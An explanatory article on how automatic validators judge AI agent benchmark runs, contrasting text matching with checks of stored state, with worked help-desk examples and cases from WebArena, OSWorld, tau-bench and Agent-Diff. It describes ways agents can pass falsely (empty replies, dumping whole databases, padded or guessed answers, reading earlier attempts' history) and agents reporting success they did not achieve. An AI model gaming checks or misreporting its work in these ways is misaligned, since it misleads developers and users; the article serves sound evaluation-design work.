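# Automatic validators for agent tasks: checking the environment's state versus matching text

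## What a validator decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting in other software. It clicks, types, runs commands or calls an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send commands to another. To measure how well an agent works, researchers give it tasks in a simulated environment, such as a private copy of a shopping site, and count how many it completes. A validator is the program that decides whether an agent's run completed its task. Papers also use the terms "verifier", "evaluator", "grader" and "oracle", usually with the same meaning.

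A benchmark compares agents by the share of runs that the validator passes on a fixed set of tasks. Developers also use the validator's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Validator errors can therefore distort both the ranking of current agents and the training of later ones.

Validators use two kinds of evidence, text and the environment's state. Pattern matching compares text (the agent's answer, a web address, a page, or a log of actions) with an expected string or pattern. A state-based check reads the environment's stored data after the run and often compares it with the data from before the run. Many benchmarks use both methods, depending on the task.

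### A run from start to finish

Suppose an agent works at a company's help desk and receives the instruction "Assign support ticket 412 to Priya and set its priority to High." The environment is a working copy of the help-desk software, filled with invented tickets and staff. Its state is everything it stores at one moment, including database rows, files and settings. At the start, the row for ticket 412 has no assignee and a priority of Medium. The agent opens the ticket, picks Priya from a menu, changes the priority, presses Save and writes "Done". The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, said and did during that run, in order.

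*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes such an environment with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the state that follows each action. An observation is only a partial view of the state, typically a page or a screenshot, and the trajectory contains only these views. If the Save button fails without a warning, for example, the last screenshot still shows Priya's name in the form, but the database row is empty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

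Every run also has to start from the same state, or the second agent to try the task would find ticket 412 already assigned to Priya. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that reset their websites to a fixed starting state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs each task in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and starts it from a snapshot of the machine's complete state. Data left by earlier runs can hinder an agent or give it an unfair advantage. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain such an advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

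Five benchmarks supply most of the evidence on validators:

- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's content management system.
- *WorkArena*, by Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), has 33 tasks, in 19,912 variants, on ServiceNow, a commercial platform on which companies run IT support and other office work.
- OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as spreadsheets, email and image editing, each with its own evaluation script.
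- AppWorld, as Abrich (2026) describes it in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, simulates everyday apps that agents operate through APIs, and grades each run with unit tests (small pass-or-fail programs) over the changes in the apps' databases.
- *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), also written tau-bench, has the agent serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and compares the database at the end with a goal state.

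### What each kind of task leaves behind

The instruction about ticket 412 asks for a change to stored data. A user could also ask who holds the ticket, or ask the agent to open the ticket's page. Zhou and colleagues divide their tasks the same way, into information seeking ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), site navigation ("Checkout merge requests assigned to me"), and content and configuration (posting a question to a forum). *WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's audited re-release of the same tasks, keeps these categories and labels them RETRIEVE, NAVIGATE and MUTATE.

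The division matters because each kind of task leaves different evidence. An agent that finds out who holds ticket 412 leaves the database as it was, so the validator can check only the agent's reply. Comparing the data before and after would show at most that the agent broke nothing. An agent that opens the right page leaves a web address and some page content in the browser, but both disappear if it moves to another page. Only assigning the ticket leaves a lasting trace in the help desk's database. The validator can check the assignment directly by reading the row, or indirectly from text such as a confirmation page or the agent's own report.

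WorkArena includes all three situations. For questions about charts, Drouin and colleagues look for key numbers and labels in the agent's reply. For menu navigation, they check that the agent reached the expected location, and for forms and catalogue orders, they query the database for the records the agent created. Some of their tasks don't fit neatly into any of the three. Sorting a list changes only what the page displays, and logging in as another user changes the session.

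Some tasks require both a change to stored data and an answer. One customer in τ-bench wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two different options would save. Yao and colleagues compute the reward as a product of two terms, each 0 or 1. One term is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the other is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". So even τ-bench, which is known for comparing databases, matches text when a task calls for an answer. Designers can choose between checking text and checking stored data mainly for tasks, or parts of tasks, that change something.

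### The four possible verdicts

A validator passes or fails each run to indicate whether the agent completed the task. A false positive is a failed run that the validator passes, and a false negative is a successful run that it fails.

A crude validator for ticket 412 might search the agent's closing message for the words "Priya" and "High". It would pass an agent that never pressed Save but wrote "Priya now has ticket 412, priority High", which is a false positive. It would also fail an agent that made both changes and wrote "All done", which is a false negative.

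Both labels depend on how success is defined. Suppose the agent makes both changes to ticket 412 and also closes ticket 413, which nobody mentioned. Closing ticket 413 is a side effect, an unrequested change to stored data. Abrich defines a correct run as one that makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. A pass here is a false positive under that definition, but it is correct under one that covers only ticket 412. A definition of success can also include the agent's conduct. Yao and colleagues note that a full reward on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

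Measuring a validator's error rate also requires a second judgment of each run, which is treated as correct. Abrich wrote a separate program to inspect the saved data before the benchmark's own validator graded the run. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had language models and people review runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Their sample included no runs marked as passes, so it could reveal false negatives but not false positives.

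Three numbers describe how a validator performs against that truth:

- Recall, written r, is the share of really successful runs that the validator passes.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of failed runs that the validator passes.
- Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with one minus precision. Both have the number of wrongly passed runs as the numerator. The denominator is the number of runs that actually failed the task for the false positive rate, and the number of runs the validator passed for one minus precision, so a false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of passes are wrong.

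### How much a pass is worth

Precision depends on the agent as well as the validator. Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs that really complete their task. Successful runs that pass make up p·r of all runs, and failed runs that pass make up (1 − p)·f. So

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

A validator with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 passes 90% of successful runs and 5% of failed ones. If half of 2,000 runs succeed, it passes 900 of the 1,000 successes and 50 of the 1,000 failures, so its precision, the share of passes that are real successes, is about 95%. If a weaker agent succeeds in only one run in twenty, the same validator passes 90 of the 100 successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures. Its precision drops to about 49% because there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake.

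The same arithmetic gives the share of fail verdicts that are wrong, which moves the other way:

| True success rate | Passes that are real (precision) | Fails that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 48.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% |

Passes need checking when the agent is weak, and fails need checking when it is strong. Both cases occur in practice. The best model that Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld in 2024 scored 12.24%, and the best agent in the original WebArena experiments scored 14.41%, while people completed more than 70% of the tasks on each. Agents have improved a lot since then, but a benchmark's average still hides hard tasks on which p is close to zero, and a lone pass on one of those tasks is suspect.

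Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see what would improve precision. The odds that a pass is real equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/f. In the example r/f is 18, so at a 5% success rate the odds are 18 to 19. Raising recall from 0.9 to 1 lifts precision only from 49% to 51%. Getting precision back to 95% would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.25%, so that the validator passes about one failed run in 400.

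The formula simplifies by treating r and f as fixed properties of the validator. In practice, validators repeat their mistakes. Abrich edited correct runs to introduce errors and applied each edit to several variants of the same task. In 107 of the 109 groups with more than one usable run, the validator gave every run the same verdict. An average f of 5% can therefore describe a benchmark in which the validator for one task in twenty passes every run and the others never pass a failed run. On the faulty task, precision equals p, so a pass carries no information. The value of f also depends on the agent. The keyword search for "Priya" and "High" passes every failed run of an agent that always repeats the instruction in its closing message, but no failed run of an agent that only writes "Done".

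### When the task itself is at fault

A validator with perfect precision and recall can still produce a misleading score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a score to reflect an agent's ability. Outcome validity requires that a positive result indicates success at the task. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which includes both conditions, to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven violated outcome validity and seven violated task validity.

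Precision and recall measure outcome validity. One failure that Zhu and colleagues cite comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a validator runs unit tests on the agent's fix. The tests can miss edge cases, so a wrong fix may pass.

Zhu and colleagues' best-known example of broken task validity is from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks because it changes nothing, and its 38% score beats that of an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the leading models. Whether those passes are false positives is debatable. The validator was right if the task is only to leave the booking alone, but wrong if the agent also had to look up the fare rules and turn the customer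 down. Zhu and colleagues reasonably list the defect under both conditions, which means that an audit of precision alone could miss it.

A task can also be invalid because no agent can complete it. One OSWorld task concerned the computer's battery percentage, but Dong and colleagues found that the virtual machine had no battery data to read. "Fail" was the correct verdict because no run completed the task, but it gave no information about any agent. Dong and colleagues count such broken tasks separately from false negatives because the task needs fixing, not the validator. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task.

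Benchmark developers commonly guard against errors by supplying a reference solution, a sequence of actions that completes the task. Drouin and colleagues wrote one for every WorkArena task, as a script that drives the browser. If the reference solution passes, the task is possible and the validator accepts at least one correct run. This doesn't test the false positive rate, because a validator that passed everything would also pass the reference solution. Running an agent that does nothing is a quick check for false positives. It should fail on ticket 412, and a pass would reveal a fault before any real agent had run.

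## Matching text in answers, pages and action logs

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's validators from five ways of comparing text. These validators check the agent's final answer, the address in the browser, or part of a page. Later benchmarks have reused these comparisons. For example, *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, follows the same protocol.

| Check | What it reads | When it passes the run | Example from WebArena |
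|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The agent's answer | The answer is identical to the reference | The customer with the most cancellations: "Samantha Jones" |
| Required substring | The agent's answer | The answer contains every required string | A customer's details: "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | The agent's answer | A language model finds the answer equivalent to the reference | Travel times: "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
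| Address match | The browser's final address | The address is the expected one | The list of merge requests assigned to the user |
| Page contents | Text that a locator finds on a page | The text equals or contains the required strings | A new forum post containing "a car in NYC" |

A locator is a short piece of code that fetches the relevant content, such as the body of the newest post.

### Answers

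Exact match suits answers with one standard form, but it fails correct answers in any other form. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tests a web agent of the same name on WebArena, lists corrections to the benchmark's validators for 82 of its 812 tasks. In one of these tasks, the expected answer was 4125785000, so the validator would fail the reply "The phone number is 4125785000".

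A false positive under exact match usually comes from a lucky guess. For several tasks, the expected answer was just "Yes" or "No", for example to whether something is closed, so an agent that never looked would often guess right. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend answers complex enough to prevent guessing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide that rates guessing as a moderate problem if it would succeed at least 10% of the time, and guessing on a yes-or-no question would succeed far more often than that.

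Requiring a substring solves the phone number problem because the check ignores the surrounding text, but it does so even when that text changes the answer. If the required string is "10", a reply of "100" passes. If it is "closed", "not closed" passes too. Zhu and colleagues warn about such negation, and about agents that list every possible answer. Asked who holds ticket 412, an agent could pass by replying with the whole staff list, which includes the correct answer, "Priya". In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks use text copied from the database as the reference, so an agent that dumps the entire database into its reply passes them. Substring checks also produce false negatives. One WebArena task required "914km", so the reply "914 km" fails.

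Fuzzy match uses a language model to compare answers, which makes it a simple LLM judge. The original prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and instructs GPT-4 to grade the agent's answer as a teacher would. The verdict can be "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and only "correct" scores a point. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. With a sample that small, the error rate could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. But 60% of the answers that needed the model were dates or durations, and GPT-4 made no mistakes on 1,800 computer-generated comparisons of that kind.

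Even a good judge will reject correct answers if the code gives it the wrong reference to compare them with. In five tasks that called for a driving time and a walking time, the validator compared the agent's whole reply with the driving time alone, such as "driving: 2min", and then with the walking time alone. A complete reply was at best "partially correct" against each half, so it scored zero. Yang and colleagues point out that no answer could pass, including the reference answer. They merged the halves into one reference. They also told the judge to accept additional information that doesn't contradict the reference, which removes other false negatives but gives agents more room to pad their answers.

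The clearest false positives under fuzzy match come from WebArena's deliberately impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that the shop doesn't publish. The expected answer is "N/A", but Zhu and colleagues found that the judge also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing passes. They estimate that this fault and the padding of answers together inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Even a written "N/A" is weak evidence that the agent recognized an impossible task, because an agent that gives up easily will write it too. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop at impossible tasks, it passed 78% of them but also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones.

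The judge also differs from paper to paper, which makes scores harder to compare. *WebChoreArena* uses GPT-4o, while the WebArena evaluation in *Surfer 2* (2025) takes a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting reduces random variation between verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake that all five judges make.

None of the answer checks can show that stored data changed, so an agent that replies "Done" about ticket 412 can pass without saving anything. Zhou and colleagues use answer checks for questions, and check URLs and page contents for tasks that involve navigating or making changes.

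### Addresses and page contents

An address match can fail because one page often has several addresses. WebArena's shop shows the same headphones at their own address and at the address of a filtered view of the electronics category. The content is identical, but the original validator accepted only the first address.

A check based only on where the agent ended up can also pass a run in which the agent reached the right page and did nothing there. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that should retrieve some data but misunderstands the task and only navigates. The original check passed such a run.

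Reading a page's contents brings the validator closer to the state, because the server usually builds the page from its database. For the task of asking on a forum about needing a car in New York, the validator finds the address of the latest post, checks that the post is in the "nyc" forum, opens it and searches the text for "a car in NYC". (Zhou and colleagues also allow a locator to query the database directly, which makes the check a state-based one.)

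How closely a check of page text matches a check of the stored state depends on which copy of the page the validator reads. If it reopens ticket 412 after the run, the server builds the page from the stored row, so an unsaved "Priya" doesn't appear. If it reads the page the agent left open, the unsaved name is still there and the run passes. Some WebArena checks read an unsent form on purpose. In one group of tasks, the agent is told to draft an email to the shop owner through the contact form, and the validator reads the text left in the form. Yang and colleagues report that every capable agent they tested would send the message unless told otherwise, which empties the form and fails the task. They kept this check because it roughly fits the wording of the task, though they call its results questionable.

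Page checks use the same exact and substring comparisons, so they can also reject acceptable text that is worded differently. One task asked for a notice about a meetup on Dec 15th, and the validator searched the post for "Dec 15th". A post that said "December 15th" failed. Another task told the agent to post the question "is car necessary in NYC", and an agent failed because it corrected the grammar by adding "a" before "car".

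Adding alternatives to the list of accepted strings helps only up to a point. One task was to write a post about how Midjourney, an image generator, could help a particular field, and the validator required the words "midjourney" and "help". Yang and colleagues added six alternatives to "help", including "assist", "enhance" and "revolutionize". The validator would still reject a post explaining that Midjourney could speed up the work, yet "Help, Midjourney is down" would satisfy both word checks.

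Locators break when a page changes. Many of OSWorld's browser tasks use real websites, and their validators find content by features of the page's code, such as an element's class name. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked because the sites had changed. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed all 13 broken tasks.

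### Logs of actions

A validator can also compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence, as many benchmarks before WebArena did. Zhou and colleagues objected that this method doesn't check whether the actions achieved the goal and doesn't allow for other solutions.

Suppose the reference sequence for ticket 412 is to open the ticket from the list, pick Priya, set the priority to High and press Save. An agent could also set the priority before picking Priya, and it could reach the ticket through the search box or a direct link. With two possible orders and three ways to reach the ticket, there are six correct sequences, but a validator with one reference accepts only one of them. Each further choice multiplies the number, and storing more references helps only with the routes that the benchmark's designers foresee. Matching action logs can also produce false positives, because the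 log contains a click on Save whether or not the save succeeded.

WebArena Verified uses a narrower log, which records the traffic between the browser and the server. The validator checks this log for the request that carries out the task, including its address, method and response code. If all six routes end with the browser sending the same request, the check accepts them all. The check also doesn't depend on the page's layout. Because the log is a file, researchers can correct a validator and regrade old runs without starting the websites.

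This check still assumes that the agent works through the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Baya, that works through an API instead. Baya turns the user's request into a program before it sees any of the live website, so that malicious text on a page can't divert it. The program then makes the API calls. When an agent creates a forum post, WebArena Verified may require the browser to submit a particular form and the server to answer with code 302, a redirect. Baya can create the same post without sending that request, so the network check finds nothing to match and fails a correct run.

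The steps for completing a task through a website and through its API can have very little in common. In WebArena's shop, a customer reorders an item by opening the order history and clicking "Reorder". Through the API, the agent has to look up the customer's ID, find the item, create a cart, add the item, supply shipping and billing details and submit the order.

To evaluate Baya, Chow and colleagues dropped the network checks and returned to WebArena's answer and page checks. Where the original task called for an address match, they required the agent to report something found only on the target page. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three language models, against 66.7% for an agent that chose browser and API actions one at a time. These results call for some caution because Baya's developers adapted the validators themselves. However, they also gave the competing agents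 credit for passing WebArena Verified's own check, which could only raise those agents' scores.

### How far better matching can go

For WebArena Verified, ServiceNow audited all 812 tasks and replaced both substring matching and the LLM judge. The agent must return its answer as JSON, a text format with named fields, giving the type of operation, a status code and any data the user asked for. The validator converts each value according to its type before comparing it, with rules for dates, currency, coordinates and other common types. In a sample task about monthly order counts, a reply that mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March" and "April" passes because the validator converts them all to full month names. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check of this kind, and tasks that involve navigation or changes typically have network checks as well.

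Typed comparison removes most of the faults in the answer checks. It treats 10 and 100 as different numbers, and it doesn't accept a list of the whole staff when the answer is one name. An agent can't add "not" to a field that holds only a name or a count. An agent facing an impossible task must choose a code such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply no longer passes. The agent that only navigates when it should retrieve data now fails, because its answer gives the wrong type of operation.

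No comparison rule can make up for a wrong reference answer. In one original task, the stored distance was 748m, which Yang and colleagues corrected to 778m. Only an audit finds such errors, and audits miss some. Even with the revised instructions from WebArena Verified, Chow and colleagues set aside 42 of 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably.

Under the stricter format, an agent can also fail by doing the task but picking the wrong label. For example, one original WebArena task asks the agent to open an issue to check whether it is closed, which could count as navigation or retrieval. Zhu and colleagues treat breaking a stated format as a real failure. This is fair when the instructions make the format clear, but the score then partly measures how well the agent follows the format.

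For ticket 412, the structured answer would give the operation as MUTATE and the status as SUCCESS. Like "done", this is only the agent's own report, so a validator needs separate evidence that the ticket changed. ServiceNow's paper abstract describes that evidence as backend state, meaning the data on the server, while its online documentation describes network checks. The difference matters because a response code shows how the server answered a request but not what it stored in the database. The abstract and the documentation probably describe different versions of the benchmark, since the abstract gives 137 tasks in the hard subset and the documentation gives 258.

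ServiceNow reports that the new validators reduce false negatives by "approximately 11%" on one baseline agent. Read literally, that is a relative reduction, but the abstract doesn't rule out a fall of 11 percentage points. If the old validators wrongly failed 20 of every 100 successful runs, a relative reduction would leave about 18 wrong verdicts, and a fall of 11 percentage points would leave 9. The abstract gives no corresponding figure for false positives, so we can't tell from the 11% whether precision improved.

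*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports what looks like a far stronger figure, 99.87% agreement between its validators and a GPT-5.1 judge. The validators are programs similar to WebArena's functions, and the judged runs came from a "teacher" agent that followed plans refined by people. The benchmark recreates three websites in six designs from different eras of the web, and most of its 231 goals have a text answer. Its shop generates a unique confirmation code when an order goes through, so even a purchase can leave a string that is hard to guess.

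However, the judge passed 757 of the teacher's 768 runs, so a validator that passed every run would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. If the 99.87% agreement refers to the same runs, the validator and the judge disagreed on only one. The figure also gives little information about false positives, because the judge failed only 11 runs. A validator that caught all 11 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence.

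Agreement with a judge also doesn't account for the judge's own errors. If the validator and the judge disagree on 0.13% of runs, their error rates differ by at most 0.13 percentage points, so if the judge is wrong on 5% of runs, the validator is wrong on about 5% too. They are especially likely to share mistakes when they work from the same transcript and reference answer, because an error in either affects both. A person who looks up the answer independently on the website is less likely to repeat an error in the reference answer, though people also make mistakes, and Yang and colleagues saw high variance among their human annotators.

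## Reading the state and comparing it with the goal

A state-based check of ticket 412 ignores the agent's closing message and looks up the ticket in the help desk's stored data. The lookup is one of seven steps, and a mistake in any of them can produce a wrong verdict:

1. Reset the environment to a known start.
2. Run the check before the agent acts, and confirm that it fails.
3. Let the agent work until it stops or runs out of time.
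4. Read the stored data through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent's report.
5. Normalise the data, which means putting it into a standard form and dropping details that don't matter, such as the time of the last edit.
6. Compare the result with the goal.
7. Return a verdict, usually pass or fail but sometimes a partial score.

The check before the run catches tasks that are already complete. If the starting data assigned ticket 412 to Priya by mistake, an agent that did nothing could pass. This is more likely when software fills in each task's details at random, as it does with the names, dates and settings in the 116 phone tasks of *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024). According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), AndroidWorld's setup code reduces the risk of faulty tasks, but no automatic process checks every generated version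 for feasibility, coherence and "non-triviality", which a task that is complete at the start clearly lacks.

For some tasks, such as forbidden requests in τ-bench, the right outcome is an unchanged database. The check should therefore pass before the agent does anything, so the validator also needs other evidence.

Agents' own reports are wrong often enough to justify reading the state separately. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows software, including a dental practice system called DSWin. One agent reported that it had added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but the stored row had the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. With expert-written instructions, the six agents reported success in 97 runs, going by the published percentages. In 19 of those runs, the validators found a wrong answer or an invalid end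 state.

Agents can also fail to report that they have finished a task. In *D-GARA*, a benchmark of phone agents facing interruptions such as pop-ups, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that small models may do this, while larger ones may signal "done" too early.

A validator can also read the data too soon, while the agent's work is still unsaved in an open window. Xie and colleagues deal with this in OSWorld by running commands after the agent stops, for example to save a file. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, does the same for a drawing in Adobe Illustrator. A script forces the program to save the canvas, and the validator then opens the file. This is fair if the task was only to edit the drawing, but if saving was part of the task, the script finishes the agent's work for it. For example, a validator that pressed Save on ticket 412 would wrongly pass an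 agent that filled in the form and stopped without saving.

### Ways of reading the state

The most direct method is to query the database in SQL, the standard language for such queries. A query can return every stored field, including ones that no page displays, but the validator's author has to know how the software stores its data. For example, help desk software might record Priya as user 27, and a validator that looked for "Priya" in the ticket's row would fail a correct run.

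Commercial services often don't give outsiders direct access to the database, so a validator may have to query the service's API instead. WorkArena (Drouin et al.) runs its tasks on ServiceNow's servers and uses the platform's APIs to set up and check them. An API hides the storage format, which makes the validator simpler and less likely to break when the software changes. But the validator can check only what the API returns, so it would miss a change to a field or table that the API leaves out.

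Reading the state through an API also lets researchers compare agents that work in very different ways. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) adapted tasks from WorkArena and WebArena and added new ones for ERPNext, a business management system. For the adapted tasks, they replaced stored answers and browser scripts with programs that query the running platform. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents that used a browser completed 72.2% of the 729 tasks, and agents that wrote commands in a terminal completed 72.7%. As with Baya, checking browser addresses or traffic wouldn't have worked for the terminal agents.

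On phones, validators can query the device. In AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues use the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool that gives access to the phone's files, app databases and system settings. To check a text message, their validator searches the messaging database for the right number and wording. To check a drawing, it looks for a file with the right name in the right folder. The same file check works for note-taking and media apps because they store files in the same way. *Automotive-ENV* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses adb for a simulated car cockpit and adds signals from the vehicle. AndroidWorld's checks are still in use. For instance, *MAPLE* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new phone agent.

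Some facts are hard to find in storage. One AndroidWorld task is to create a timer without starting it, and its validator reads the time shown on the screen. Chen and colleagues use the screen for every task. They call their validator "state-centered", but it searches a structured description of the current screen, for example for a button labelled "Liked". This is closer to WebArena's page checks than to a database query, and it can also be wrong if the app displays a change before storing it. Human reviewers check all of its verdicts.

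Desktop programs keep their data in many formats, so a single query language isn't enough. Xie and colleagues split the checking between two kinds of function. A getter fetches the relevant material, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the layout of a window. An evaluator then compares it with what the task requires. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the remaining cookies and the evaluator checks whether any are from Amazon. Getters can also fetch the correct answer when it changes over time, such as a researcher's citation count.

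This arrangement can cover almost any program, but it takes a lot of work. OSWorld needed 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks, and some required reverse engineering, for instance to decrypt account details in the email program Thunderbird. Writing and examining the evaluation for one task took about two hours on average.

### Three ways to state the goal

Once the validator has the data, it needs something to compare it with. The strictest option is a golden state, a stored copy of the end state that a correct run should leave. Yao and colleagues use one in τ-bench. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) do the same in *OpenApps*, a set of six simple apps such as a calendar and a to-do list. They write the reward as

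r = δ[s_t = s_target]

Here s_t is the complete state of the apps at step t, s_target is the golden state, and δ is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Comparing complete states is practical because the apps are small enough for a few short text files to hold their entire state.

An equality check detects any difference in the data it covers. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) say in *Agent-Diff* that τ-bench doesn't check whether unrelated data changed. That is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' description, in which the final database must be identical to the goal state. But equality checks also reject harmless differences, so they suit tasks with exactly one acceptable final state.

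A less strict option is to list conditions on the final state. For ticket 412, the assignee must be user 27 and the priority must be High. Many of AndroidWorld's validators work this way, with functions such as "event exists" and "file exists". The conditions are short and easy to read, and they allow the rest of the data to vary. But they can't distinguish what the agent did from what was there before. If the task is to create a calendar event and an identical event is already in the calendar, "event exists" passes an agent that did nothing.

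The third option is to put conditions on the state diff, the list of records added, deleted and changed during the run. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, describes its validators as looking for differences from the machine's initial state. For DSWin's patient records, Reintjes and colleagues compare copies of the database from before and after the run and accept only the intended changes. The event that was already in the calendar wouldn't appear in the diff, so it would no longer cause a false positive.

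A diff requires reading the data twice, and the validator must be able to match each old record with its new version. It also cannot pass a run in which the right action was to change nothing, unless the designer writes a condition for an empty diff.

### Added, deleted and modified records

Agent-Diff gives the most exact account of a diff check. It has 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Pysklo and colleagues store each service's data in database tables and copy those tables before and after the run. They call the two copies of a table T_before and T_after, and define

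added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

modified = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "without", so the first line gives the rows in the later copy but not the earlier one. In the third line, x is a row from before the run and x′ is a row from after it. The primary key, pk, is the field that identifies a row, such as the ticket number. A pair of rows counts as modified if the key is the same and any other field differs.

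Read literally, the definitions overlap. When an agent edits ticket 412, the new version of the row counts as added because it isn't in T_before, and the old version counts as deleted because it isn't in T_after. The pair also counts as modified. A rule against deleting tickets would then fail every correct run.

Matching rows by key first fixes this. A row was added if its key appears only in the copy taken after the run, deleted if its key appears only in the copy taken before, and modified if its key appears in both copies but the rest of the row differs. The worked example below uses this version.

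The designer then states the goal as one or more assertions about the diff. Each assertion has four parts:

- the kind of change (added, deleted or modified)
- the table in which it should appear
- conditions on the record's fields
- the number of records that should match

Checking the number of matching records catches repeated actions. If the task is to create one calendar event and the agent creates it twice, two records match instead of one and the assertion fails.

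A state-based check may still have to match text, because field conditions can require an exact value or only a substring. If the task is to post a message about a delay, the diff shows that the agent posted something to the right channel, but the validator still has to check the wording. Any rule for checking it can fail in the ways described for WebArena's forum posts.

Assertions also allow partial scores. Pysklo and colleagues report both the share of tasks in which an agent satisfied every assertion and a score based on the share of assertions it satisfied. These measures can rank agents differently. When agents had no documentation for the services, Grok 4.1 Fast had a slightly higher score than Gemini 3 Flash, 74.9 against 73.8, but it fully completed 52% of the tasks, against 67% for Gemini. Partial scores give more information about how far an agent got, which can help in training,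 but a user who wanted the whole task done would prefer Gemini in this case.

### Ticket 412 from start to finish

Suppose the help desk keeps its tickets in a table called "tickets", and that Priya is user 27. A correct run changes the table as follows:

| Ticket | Copy | Assignee | Priority | Last edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Before | none | Medium | 09:00 |
| 412 | After | 27 | High | 10:14 |
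| 413 | Before | none | Low | 09:00 |
| 413 | After | none | Low | 09:00 |

Both ticket numbers appear in both copies, so the run neither added nor deleted tickets. Ticket 413 is the same in each copy, so the diff contains one modified record, ticket 412, with three changed fields. The assignee went from none to 27, the priority from Medium to High, and the time of the last edit from 09:00 to 10:14. The validator ignores the time because it depends on when the agent pressed Save.

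One assertion is enough to state the goal:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of change | Modified |
| Table | tickets |
| Field conditions, after the run | ticket = 412, assignee = 27, priority = High |
| Expected count | 1 |

Before the agent acts, the two copies are identical, so the diff is empty. No record matches the assertion, and the check correctly fails.

Suppose three agents try the task, and each ends with the message "Priya now has ticket 412, priority High". The first agent makes both changes and saves them. The second fills in the form but never presses Save. The third opens ticket 413 by mistake, makes both changes there and saves them.

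| Run | Diff, without edit times | Matching records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 412: assignee none → 27, priority Medium → High | 1 | Pass |
| Only claims success | Empty | 0 | Fail |
| Edits the wrong ticket | 413: assignee none → 27, priority Low → High | 0 | Fail |

The keyword search for "Priya" and "High" would pass all three runs. The diff check gets all three right, and its record of what changed shows why each failed run went wrong.

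The other two ways of stating the goal would give the same verdicts here. Conditions on the final state would apply only to ticket 412, which was unchanged in both failed runs. A golden state would differ from the final data in both runs, provided that the comparison left out the edit times.

The three methods give different results if an agent correctly edits ticket 412 but also edits ticket 413. Comparison with the golden state would detect the extra edit. Conditions on ticket 412 alone would still pass, and so would the single assertion, because exactly one record still matches it. However, Agent-Diff also has a rule that fails runs with unexplained changes.

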